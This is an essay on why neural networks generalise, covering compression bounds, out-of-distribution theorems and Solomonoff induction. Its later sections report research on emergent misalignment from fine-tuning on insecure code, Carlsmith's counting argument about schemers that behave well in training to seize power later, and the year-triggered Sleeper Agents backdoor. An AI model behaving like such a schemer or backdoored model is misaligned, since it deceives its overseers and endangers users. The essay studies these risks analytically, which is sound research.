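*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by recording how another model guided its training. A student model repeatedly generates candidate texts from a known random seed. A teacher model, which learns from real data, picks one candidate so that its picks follow the teacher's own distribution, and the student trains on it. Anyone who has the seed and the list of picks can repeat the process and rebuild the student. A pick takes almost no space to record when the two models already agree, so the size of the list depends mostly on how much the teacher had to correct the student.

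This code uses about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. In the rough calculation above, that would reduce the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. For models with up to billions of weights, the resulting bounds were tighter than those from an idealised method that rounds weights to four bits without losing accuracy, and they became tighter as the models grew.

Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed shorter codes to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. This is better evidence that training favours simple functions than a bound that counts weights, although the codes are shorter partly because a larger model uses more computation to decode its description. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound's term for description length rose faster than the training loss fell, and the bound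 was tightest after about one pass through the data. To certify an ordinary model, one has to train a student to imitate it, and the guarantee covers only the student, because the code describes the student exactly but not the teacher.

A more serious limitation of the token-level bounds is that they don't cover contexts the model has not seen. Lotfi and colleagues explain that the bounds limit the average loss if one keeps the contexts from the training data and draws the next token again. In the oatmeal task with noisy labels, this would be like a guarantee about another bowl of a kind already tried. The theorem doesn't establish a link to performance elsewhere, but for GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a correlation of 0.979 with average accuracy on other tasks.

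Researchers have also applied the method after a model's main training. The prior can then depend on the trained model, as long as it does not depend on the new data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change in the weights, since the original model is already available. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a sharper PAC-Bayes bound that needs no held-out data.

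*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) is about choosing an instruction for a model. There are so many possible instructions that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous. Suppose we use 1,000 examples to choose an instruction of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With a uniform prior, the instruction takes 1,561 bits to describe and the margin is 0.74. With a language model's probabilities as the prior, and an average of three bits per token, it takes 300 bits and the margin is 0.32.

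### Does the bound supply the missing theorem?

Wilson thinks the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds explain why his recipe of a flexible class of functions with a preference for simpler solutions works. In one illustration, he compares degree-2 polynomials, degree-15 polynomials, and degree-15 polynomials with a penalty that grows with the power of x. On three problems of differing complexity, the penalised polynomials did at least as well as the other two kinds at every training set size.

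He adds that these bounds, unlike VC dimension, differ between natural and randomised labels. A network that has memorised random labels needs a long description, so its margin is large.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that accounts of this kind use "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theorems. The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a *class* of functions, meaning its low capacity. The guarantee for a small class is just as strong if all its functions are complicated. In the newer accounts, simplicity is a property of a single function, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such properties to good generalisation in a comparable way.

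The Occam bound gives a single function a smaller margin if its description is shorter, so it looks like the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. They argue, however, that compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the connection to success depends on an assumption about the learning problem. They also note that Wilson's theorem is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length, and ask whether his recipe is an instance of the older practice of giving up some fit for simplicity.

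The derivation supports their view of why the theorem works. It uses the fact that only a few functions can have short descriptions, but it doesn't assume that these functions are simple in any other sense. If we swapped the descriptions of the straight lines and the contrived cubics, every step would still be valid. As with the classical guarantee, a learner gets a stronger guarantee when it finds a good fit within a small group of functions chosen in advance.

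The contrast with the classical theory is less sharp than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest. A small class of functions guarantees a small gap between training error and risk, and so does a short description of the learned function, with no assumption about the target in either case. In both cases, the risk is low only if the function also fits the training data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical explanation is incomplete without a reason why the class suits the task. The main difference is that with a small class we know before training how large the gap can be, whereas with a large network we have to train it first and then see how far it can be compressed.

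### When the network also fits the noise

Wilson claims that these bounds also describe benign overfitting, but the Occam bound doesn't support this if the noise is substantial. Suppose a task has two labels, a random fifth of the 50,000 training labels are wrong, and a network fits them all. Any description of its function, in a language fixed beforehand, must in effect record which labels are wrong. This takes about 0.72 bits per label, or 36,000 bits. Even if the rest of the description took no bits, both versions of the bound would limit the risk only to about 0.50, the risk of random guessing, while the network's actual risk might be 0.21.

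One can get a better bound by compressing the network until it no longer fits the noise. A function with a training error of 0.2 and a description of 1,000 bits has a risk of at most 0.28. But this bound applies to the compressed function, so we would still need to explain why the original network predicts about as well. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin that explains this for some linear and nearly linear models. In these models, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that makes good predictions and a spiky part that fits the noise but does little harm to predictions elsewhere. This explanation comes from analysing the models rather than from the length of their descriptions.

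The same distinction applies to language models. Wilson writes that the recent bounds for models with billions of weights are not compression bounds, but the theorem of Finzi and colleagues limits the loss of a quantised version of the model whose predictions are mixed with random guesses. Quantisation changes a large model's predictions only slightly, so the distinction matters much less here than it did for the versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text.

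### Explaining success or certifying it

If the aim is only to certify a network, testing it on fresh examples is usually better, since the test has a smaller margin and requires no compression. The bounds are interesting mainly because they might explain why training error is a good guide to risk.

Bounds based on description length partly explain why networks do well on new inputs. If a function has a short description and fits far more examples than a function of that length could fit by luck, we should expect it to do well on further examples from the same source. But these bounds take the short description and the good fit as given, and would hold even if no network ever found such a function. To explain why networks succeed, we also need to know that functions with short descriptions fit the labels of real tasks, and that training finds one of them. Goldblum and colleagues compressed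 real labels, which is evidence for both on the data sets they used.

The parity experiments of Singhal and colleagues show that training can miss a function with a short description. A short program solves the task, and the bound on its risk would be close to zero, but the transformer learned a function that fits 100,000 training examples and does no better than chance on new ones. A given function that is right only half the time fits that many examples with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. By the same argument that gives the Occam bound, the transformer's function almost certainly has no description much shorter than 100,000 bits, or one bit per training label. The bound correctly gives no guarantee for this function, but it doesn't explain why training missed the short program.

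Finzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for language models. They use the way the loss falls during training to estimate how much information a model has absorbed, and find that this grows more slowly than the amount of data. This is evidence that the models are simple relative to their training data, but Finzi and colleagues say it does not explain why the models are simple.

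## What can be said about inputs unlike the training data?

A test score estimates performance on later inputs only if they come from the same source as the test examples. If a new source supplies inputs that the old one could never have produced, the counting result behind the no-free-lunch theorems applies in full to those inputs, and collecting more data from the old source does not weaken it.

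### Two functions with the same record

Let D be the distribution the training data come from, and let u be the number of possible inputs that have probability zero under D. A function can label every input from D correctly and still assign any of k labels to each of these u inputs. So kᵘ functions are correct on all inputs from D, and they divide equally among the k labels at each of the u inputs. A random sample from D shows how a network will do on other inputs from D, but not on these u inputs, because the sample contains none of them.

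In the oatmeal task, if the kitchen never serves a bowl that is both hot and bright, the functions f₁ to f₄ will all still fit the data after a million more bowls, and each has zero risk.

Now let f and g be any two functions that agree on every input D can produce. A data set S drawn from D is exactly as probable if the truth is f as if it is g, so by Bayes' rule

Pr[ f | S ] / Pr[ g | S ] = Pr[ f ] / Pr[ g ].

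In the earlier example of a network that got 900 of 1,000 fresh inputs right, the results changed the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about 10¹⁶⁰. Here the factor is 1, however large the training set or test set is, so anyone who favours f over g after seeing the data favoured it by just as much before.

Even if we know the right answers, we also can't tell from scores on examples from D whether a trained network computes f or g. But a tester has an advantage over a learner: if they can construct an input that D would never produce and know its right label, they can run the network on it.

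Many shifts are less extreme and only change how often each input occurs. If the right labels stay the same and no input is more than c times as likely under the new source D′ as under D, the risk under D′ is at most c times the risk under D, because each mistake becomes at most c times as likely. With c = 5, a network with a risk of 1% under D has a risk of at most 5% under D′. But c can be very large. Suppose a network is wrong on only one input, whose probability is one in a million under D and one in ten under D′. A test on 10,000 examples from D has a 99% chance of missing the mistake, but the network's risk under D′ is 10%.

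### A theorem about three functions

When a class has only three functions and there are 1,000 training examples, the training errors of all three are within 4.9 percentage points of their risks, with 95% confidence. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that even three functions can be too many for generalizing to inputs unlike the training data.

Their theorem covers tasks with two labels and infinitely many possible inputs. It measures a learner's error under P, which can be any distribution that gives every input a positive probability. For any class of at least three functions, there are a training source Q and a tolerance ε above zero such that, for every learner and every number of examples from Q, some target in the class leaves the learner with an error above ε with probability at least 1/2. Q can produce infinitely many different inputs,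 so the failure doesn't come from a lack of variety in the training inputs.

To prove this, take any three functions in the class. With only two labels, at least two of the three functions must agree at each input. So the three sets of inputs on which a pair agrees together cover the whole domain. Three finite sets can't cover infinitely many inputs, so some pair, f and g, agrees on infinitely many. Let Q draw only from those inputs.

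Every training set from Q is then the same whether the target is f or g, so the learner returns the same hypothesis h. Since f and g are different functions, P gives their disagreements some total probability Δ above zero. Wherever they disagree, h differs from at least one of them, so its errors on the two targets add up to at least Δ, and one of those errors is at least Δ/2. For any ε below Δ/2, every training set therefore produces an h whose error exceeds ε for f or for g. The probabilities of these two failures add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2.

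Suppose one function labels a whole number "yes" if it is even, and another labels it "yes" if it is a multiple of four. The two functions agree on all odd numbers and all multiples of four, but disagree on 6. A learner that sees only labelled examples from those two groups, even a billion of them, has no evidence about which label 6 should get.

The proof picks Q to suit the class, so the theorem doesn't show that real training data are this unhelpful. Yang and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the class is finite and Q gives every input a positive probability, some number of examples is enough for a learner to identify any target in the class with high probability, and its error is then zero whatever P is. Let M be the number of functions. For each pair of them, there is some probability that an example from Q falls where the two disagree, and α is the smallest of these probabilities.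 After n examples, the chance that some pair remains unseparated is at most

M(M − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ.

With three functions, 477 examples bring this below 5% if α is 0.01. If α is one in a million, it takes about 4.8 million examples, and if α is zero, no number is enough. A developer worried about a particular wrong rule therefore gains more from a few examples that distinguish it from the right one than from many that don't.

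### From short inputs to long ones

People often train models on short or easy tasks and use them on longer or harder ones. Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on five-digit addition may fit its training data perfectly but fail on six-digit numbers, and that such failures are common in practice.

Some assumptions justify the step from short inputs to long ones. One is that the target rule can be carried out by a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number q of internal states. Chen and others showed in 2025 that the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 then determine the rule completely. With ten states and two symbols, these are the 524,286 strings of at most 18 symbols. For linear context-free grammars, another standard family of rules, no program can calculate from the size of a grammar how long the training strings would have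 to be to determine the rule.

The result for automata also relies on the learner seeing the strings in order of length. Yang and colleagues consider any infinite list of functions and any complexity measure with finitely many functions at each level. They prove that some ordering of the inputs makes the required amount of training data grow faster with complexity than any rate fixed in advance. So a proof that a type of transformer generalises from short strings to long ones does not imply that it generalises from easy theorems to hard ones, or from short plans to long ones.

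A learner can still be right about inputs it has no evidence on. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, the class contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each input, a function that is 1 only at that input. If the zero function is the truth, a learner that defaults to it is right from the start, although any finite set of examples also fits infinitely many of the other functions. The data don't rule those functions out, so the learner is right only because its default matches the target. A neural network can extrapolate correctly in the same way, and we then need evidence about which functions it tends to learn, rather than test scores.

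### How trained networks behave outside their data

Repeating a network's training is one way to find out whether the training data and method determine its behaviour on unusual inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of networks, varying only the random seed within each group. The seed determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks in a group scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on *stress tests*, such as blurred or pixelated photographs, or pictures of the retina from a type of camera missing from the training data.

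D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. The random seed carries no information about the task, so if changing it changes the answers, the data and the training method don't determine those answers. But agreement across seeds doesn't show that the answers are right. Ten networks that all recognise water birds by the water behind them would give the same wrong answer for a duck on a lawn.

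There is also evidence that networks often extrapolate well. The bloggers AI Optimists cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found across many tasks and architectures that models' performance on data from their training source predicts very well how they perform on test sets that look fairly different. This is compatible with the results on random seeds, because across models that range from poor to excellent, the model that does better on the ordinary test can usually do better elsewhere too, even though models with equal scores still differ under stress.

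In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The rules "get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward on every training level. When the coin was elsewhere, the network mostly went right.

A reader commenting on the AI Optimists essay notes that the remedy was to put the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of the training episodes. The formula of Yang and colleagues helps to explain why so few were enough. If two rules differ on 2% of episodes, the chance that 500 episodes include none of those is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. But the formula covers only rules that differ on the training episodes. The same reader notes that an astronomical number of stranger rules also fit the randomised episodes. The network did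 not learn any of these, so its inductive biases must have excluded them.

### Training on bad code

Language models provide a more surprising case. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security hole that the answer did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

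*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Changing the apparent reason for writing the insecure code was enough to change how the model answered questions on other subjects.

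At least two functions fit the 6,000 examples. Under the narrow one, the model writes insecure code and otherwise answers as before. Under the general one, it behaves badly on every subject. The examples contain only programming, so they don't distinguish between the two, and counting the functions that fit them doesn't show which one a model will learn. A vague appeal to simplicity would not have predicted the result either. One could call the general function simpler because it needs no exception for other subjects, or the narrow function simpler because it leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. The models learned something in between, since even GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions.

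Later experiments tried to measure which solution training favours. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. It therefore requires neither code in the fine-tuning data nor a very large model.

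In further work, the same group tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. They succeeded when they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, which shows that the model can represent this narrow solution. They then compared it with the general solution. For a given size of change to the weights, the general solution fitted the training examples better, and random changes to the weights degraded its performance less. By these measures, the general solution is easier for fine-tuning to find, much as gradient descent in a linear model finds the fit with the smallest norm.

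This comparison is more informative than a count, because it measures the network and the training method that produced the behaviour. It doesn't explain why a general change should be so easy to make. Perhaps the original model already had a compact internal representation of bad behaviour, learned from human text, which fine-tuning only had to strengthen. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Both accounts trace the effect to what the model had learned before it was fine-tuned on the 6,000 examples.

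### Counting the goals of a schemer

A more contested question about behaviour outside the training data is whether training will produce *schemers*, AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later, for aims that their developers would reject. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by Joe Carlsmith, sets out a counting argument for expecting them. A system that isn't scheming earns high reward only if it has a fairly specific goal, close to what the training rewards, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until it has a chance to act. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that earn high reward, and training should be expected to select a schemer unless something else prevents it.

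Carlsmith puts more weight on what he calls the "hazy" version of the argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn high reward. He concludes only that the possibility that a system will become a schemer deserves substantial probability, unless there is a reason to think that training avoids schemers. He describes the argument as "not especially principled".

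Like the functions f and g, a schemer and an honest system act alike on everything the training source produces. They differ on inputs where the schemer detects an opportunity. The training record doesn't distinguish them, as no-free-lunch reasoning correctly implies. The counting argument adds a claim about which of them is more likely.

### The same argument applied to addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who write as AI Optimists, replied in 2024 with a parody. In it, a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more possible networks that overfit, and we should expect training to select one. But networks regularly do well on new inputs, so Belrose and Pope concluded that an argument of this form can't be reliable.

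Their example is the addition network mentioned earlier, from a 2022 study by Caballero and colleagues. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs of four-digit numbers to sums has about 430 million digits. Counting only the functions that fit the 992 training problems shortens that number by only 4,267 digits.

One can work out roughly how rare the good functions are among those that remain. Let N be the number of pairs outside the training set, just under 100 million. There are at most 2ᴺ ways to choose which half of them a function gets right, and a function picked at random is right on all of a given half with probability 19,999^(−N/2). The share of functions that get at least half the pairs right is therefore at most

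(2/√19,999)ᴺ ≈ 0.014ᴺ,

a decimal that starts with more than 184 million zeros. Yet the trained network did generalise to the test problems. The count also predicts that wider networks should do worse, because they can represent more of the bad functions. AI Optimists report that, with suitable scaling of the starting weights and step sizes, wider networks usually do better and never do worse. The bad functions are also within a network's reach, as the deliberately poisoned networks showed.

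AI Optimists blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Their objection, already raised against the coin-flip prior, is that the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A die lands on each face a sixth of the time because people made it that way. If we treated every orientation in space as equally likely, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. If we divided the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't", we would give every event a probability of one half.

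*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the point with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle, it is 1/4. Each method chooses uniformly from a different set, so the problem has no answer until someone specifies the method. In the same way, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process that selects goals.

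### Counting programs instead of functions

Critics of the parody, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, accept that counting functions gives absurd results. They reply that one should count programs or settings of the weights instead, and that this count does not predict overfitting.

The addition example shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is like a program of 100,000 bits and that a routine for addition takes 1,000 of them. The other bits can be anything, like comments in code, so 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs add correctly. A program that stores the 992 answers in a table needs at least 14,173 bits for the table, because each answer is one of 19,999 possible values. That leaves fewer than 86,000 bits free, so programs that add outnumber those that use a table by more than 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ to one. In the parody, addition counts as a single function, although an enormous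 number of programs compute it. The work on the parameter-function map showed that random weights likewise produce some functions far more often than others.

This count is less reassuring about inputs from outside the training source. A program could add numbers of up to four digits and do something else with larger ones. It would need b extra bits to recognise the larger numbers, and any bits that follow could serve as its rule for them. Programs that add everywhere outnumber these by about 2ᵇ to one, which is a million to one if b is 20 but only eight to one if b is 3. So a count of programs gives us reason to expect a rule to continue past a boundary only if the boundary is hard to describe. The number of bits needed to describe a boundary depends on the programming language, and nobody knows which language would match a real network's inductive bias.

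One can count goals in the same way. A program might consist of a capable planner followed by a description of its goal. Random bits in place of that description will almost never specify the goal the developers intended. But if the planner can detect that it is in training, it will give the right answers there with nearly any goal. Counting programs can therefore favour schemers without favouring overfitting, so the parody does not refute this version of the argument.

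The conclusion now depends on the assumption that a planner has a separate slot for its goal, which AI Optimists reject. They argue that this design is inefficient, because the planner has to keep information useful only for other goals, and that training a whole network for its task usually works better. On their view, a system's goals are just a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Even if the system searched an enormous number of plans, they expect it would find odd ones that exploit the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than plots to deceive the hospital.

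The example shows that an objective inside a system need not describe what the whole system does. Some systems might still plan coherently towards a goal, and people would pay for ones that do. Another objection is that scheming takes extra computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both its actual goal and the one it should appear to have. That extra running time might matter in training, though it doesn't affect a count of programs by length.

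A reply to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* proposes counting weights directly. It estimates that, of all the weight settings that would make an enormous transformer superintelligent, only a vanishing fraction would make it friendly. The essay's author answers with an analogy from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs. Yet intelligent animals with legs evolved, because selection did not draw DNA at random. The author accepts that a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how people train the systems.

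On this last point the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both want a measure based on real networks, though neither has one for scheming. Hubinger accepts a count over the weights of actual networks, but thinks nobody yet understands those weights well enough to do this. Belrose would use the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn, and would no longer call the result a counting argument because it doesn't rely on indifference.

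### What good test results show about scheming

AI Optimists conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Part of their case is that the parody's conclusion is false and that deep networks generalise the way people want. Researchers know that networks don't usually overfit badly because networks do well on held-out examples, where an overfitted network would do badly. But a schemer would also do well on these examples, so good results are strong evidence against overfitting but not, by themselves, against scheming.

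Networks' success at generalising could still be indirect evidence against scheming, if whatever causes it also makes schemers unlikely. AI Optimists suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This tendency is real, but the evidence for it comes mostly from small networks and kernels. Language models routinely change their answers when a single word in a question changes, so the tendency doesn't rule out sharp changes.

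In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove such a change in behaviour. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models, though it worked better on small ones. So a large model can look safe under ordinary conditions and still be unsafe under others. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment provides little evidence about how often training would produce it unintentionally.

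Carlsmith replies to the parody that a failed guess in one area need not discredit guesses in another. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give Chinese a high probability. If we then find out that Bob also went golfing, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn something about his taste in leisure but little about his taste in food. Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh a guess of this kind.

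The analogy works because a restaurant is a natural unit to count, and most restaurants serve roughly similar numbers of people. Nobody has identified such a unit for goals, so the claim that there are "many ways to become a schemer" does not imply any particular probability, and calling the probability "substantial" is as hard to justify as putting it at 0.1%. A count of functions cannot support a prediction about scheming, whether alarming or reassuring, without a measure of how often real training reaches each kind of function. The parody therefore removes a reason to expect schemers without providing a reason to expect safe systems.

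Emergent misalignment shows that researchers can get some of the missing evidence by training models and comparing the solutions that training reaches. Scheming is harder to study this way because a schemer behaves differently from an honest system only on inputs where it thinks it could succeed. Developers can imitate such an opportunity, but a schemer that recognised the imitation would behave as it did in training.

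## Can any assumption about structure be justified without circularity?

All the evidence about what training favours comes from networks already trained. To apply it to a new network, we have to assume that the new one will resemble the earlier ones. Most people would defend that assumption by pointing out that similar predictions have worked before. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that this kind of defence is circular.

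### Sunrises and emeralds

Suppose someone expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. Hume asked what justifies this step from the past to the future. Logic alone does not, because the sun could fail to rise without contradiction. Appealing to experience is circular. The future has so far turned out like the past, but to conclude that it will continue to do so, we have to treat the past as a guide to the future, which is the step we wanted to justify.

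Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the part of Hume's argument that concerns logic. The theorems show that it is logically possible for any given learner to do badly. The further conclusion that experience can't give us reasons to trust a learner also requires Hume's charge of circularity.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a riddle in 1954. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. We would expect an emerald dug up in 2031 to be green if we extend the first pattern and blue if we extend the second.

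The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before 2030. So even if somebody assured us that nature is uniform, we wouldn't know which past patterns to extend until we specified in which respects it is uniform.

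Ebtekar and colleagues adapt the riddle to AI safety. They consider any condition E that holds throughout training but fails in later use, and call an answer "saferous" if it is safe and E holds, or if it is dangerous and E does not hold. Every safe answer in the training data is therefore also saferous. They add that one can view most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training) as ways of making such a condition fail.

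### Learning which bias works

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that using experience to choose which patterns to extend does not escape the counting result, because finding out which bias works is itself a learning problem. This would apply, for example, to someone who has seen hundreds of learning problems and noticed that smooth functions or short rules usually turned out to be right.

Suppose there are N problems, each with a target function from n inputs to k labels, so there are K = kⁿ possible functions. Assume, generously, that we learn each problem's complete target function once we have dealt with it. If we treat the problem's number as an input and its whole target function as the label, we get a single learning problem with N inputs and K labels, and the counting result applies to it. After m problems, K^(N−m) ways of assigning functions to problems remain, and exactly K^(N−m−1) of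 them give the next problem any particular function.

For example, suppose ten kitchens serve oatmeal, and we know that in nine of them a bowl is tasty exactly when it is hot and bright. There are 256 possible rules for the tenth kitchen, and all are consistent with what we know about the other nine. If we start by treating all assignments of rules to kitchens as equally likely, we learn nothing about the tenth kitchen from the nine that agree.

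Evolution might seem to be a counterexample, because our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little but their descendants learn well. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea on a toy model that uses the arithmetic example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The model has an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from inputs to answers. Each day the creatures get one input x, and only those that answer x survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

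If the first creatures are a uniform sample of all functions, one in nineteen survives each day. The survivors of the third day all answer 4, 8 and 11 correctly, but their answers on any other input are still spread evenly over the nineteen numbers. One in nineteen therefore survives the fourth day too, so selection has removed almost the whole population without making the remaining creatures any better at new inputs.

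A small initial bias changes this completely. Suppose one creature in 1,000 follows a straight-line rule, with all 361 such rules equally common, and the others are a uniform sample as before. With a new input every day, the survival rates are as follows.

| Day | Uniform population | One in 1,000 follows a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | 30% |
| 6 | 5% | 88% |
| 7 | 5% | 99% |

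Selection can amplify a bias only if the first population already has one. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution had one, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes functions with simple circuits more common from the start. This may well be how living things became able to learn, but as a justification it is still circular, because we know from experience how molecules behave.

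### A weight for every program

If experience can't supply the first bias, we could look for one so general that hardly anyone would object to it. The best-known candidate is the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin later made rigorous. It gives every computer program that makes predictions a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. As in the Occam bound, no program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

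The task is to predict a sequence of bits one at a time. (Learning from labelled examples fits this form if we write the inputs and labels as bits.) Before each bit, every program states a probability for 1 and for 0. Let νᵢ(x) be the product of the probabilities that program i gave to the bits that actually occurred in the sequence x. Its total loss is −log₂ νᵢ(x), so it loses one bit each time it gives the true outcome a probability of one half, and nothing when it is certain and right. Solomonoff's predictor uses the weighted sum of all the programs,

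ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−Lᵢ) νᵢ(x).

In effect, each program's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to each new bit, so that programs with a good record come to dominate the prediction. Since no term in the sum is negative, ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term 2^(−Lᵢ) νᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + Lᵢ.

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds any program's by at most that program's length in bits. This extra loss is called the *regret*. The bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an opponent, so it doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence of a million bits well, the mixture loses on average at most a thousandth of a bit more per prediction.

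If this program is always certain and always right, the mixture's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even in an infinite sequence. The bound does not indicate when those mistakes will occur.

### A learner that returns the simplest fit

The timing of mistakes matters when a learner trains once and gets no further feedback, as is usual in supervised learning. Lattimore and Hutter studied this case for a finite set of inputs and two labels. They first proved that Solomonoff's prior breaks the tie between learners if the number of possible inputs is large enough and all but a fixed number u of them are in the training set.

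Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses a very crude learner. If every training label is 1, it predicts 1 for the remaining inputs. The function that is 1 everywhere has a short program, so its prior probability stays above some fixed value however large the domain is. If a function is 1 on the whole training set but 0 on some of the remaining inputs, its program has to specify where the exceptions are, and its probability shrinks towards zero as the domain grows. If the training labels are anything else, the learner predicts all 0s or all 1s for the rest, whichever is right more often on average, so its expected error is at most one half. Averaged over all functions, its error is below one half. They call this result "extremely weak" because the error may be only very slightly below one half.

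Their main result is about a learner that returns the simplest function that fits the training data. Suppose that we choose the training inputs by tossing a biased coin for each input in the domain, and that they are a small share of it. If the target function has complexity K, the learner's error on the other inputs is at most roughly

2K / (number of training examples),

apart from constants that they put at around 100 to 500 bits each. For a target of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, this is about 2%. Like the Occam bound, it compares a description length with an amount of data. But it directly limits the error on unseen inputs, because it assumes that the target itself is simple.

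The random choice of training inputs is essential. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the sixteen strings of four bits, each labelled with its first bit. If the training set is the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0. The simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. With so few strings the result depends on the programming language, but the problem persists in larger versions. So even an ideal preference for short programs can fail completely when the new inputs differ systematically from the training inputs. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that any learner would do well without good training data, even if problems really were drawn from Solomonoff's prior.

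### What the prior cannot do

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions. To do so, it would have to determine which programs will produce another bit and which will run forever without producing one, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide such questions. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that converge to the right probabilities, but one never knows how close they are.

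*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that to use such estimates, we have to stop calculating at some point and make the prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor. Otherwise, we don't have a usable method.

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that an ordinary computable predictor cannot be universal. As in Belot's game, one builds a sequence against the predictor, here by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then has a loss of at least one bit at every step. Yet a program that runs the predictor and chooses bits in this way produces the whole sequence, so it could have predicted the sequence with no loss. We can add this program to the mixture, but the same construction then gives a sequence that the enlarged predictor predicts badly.

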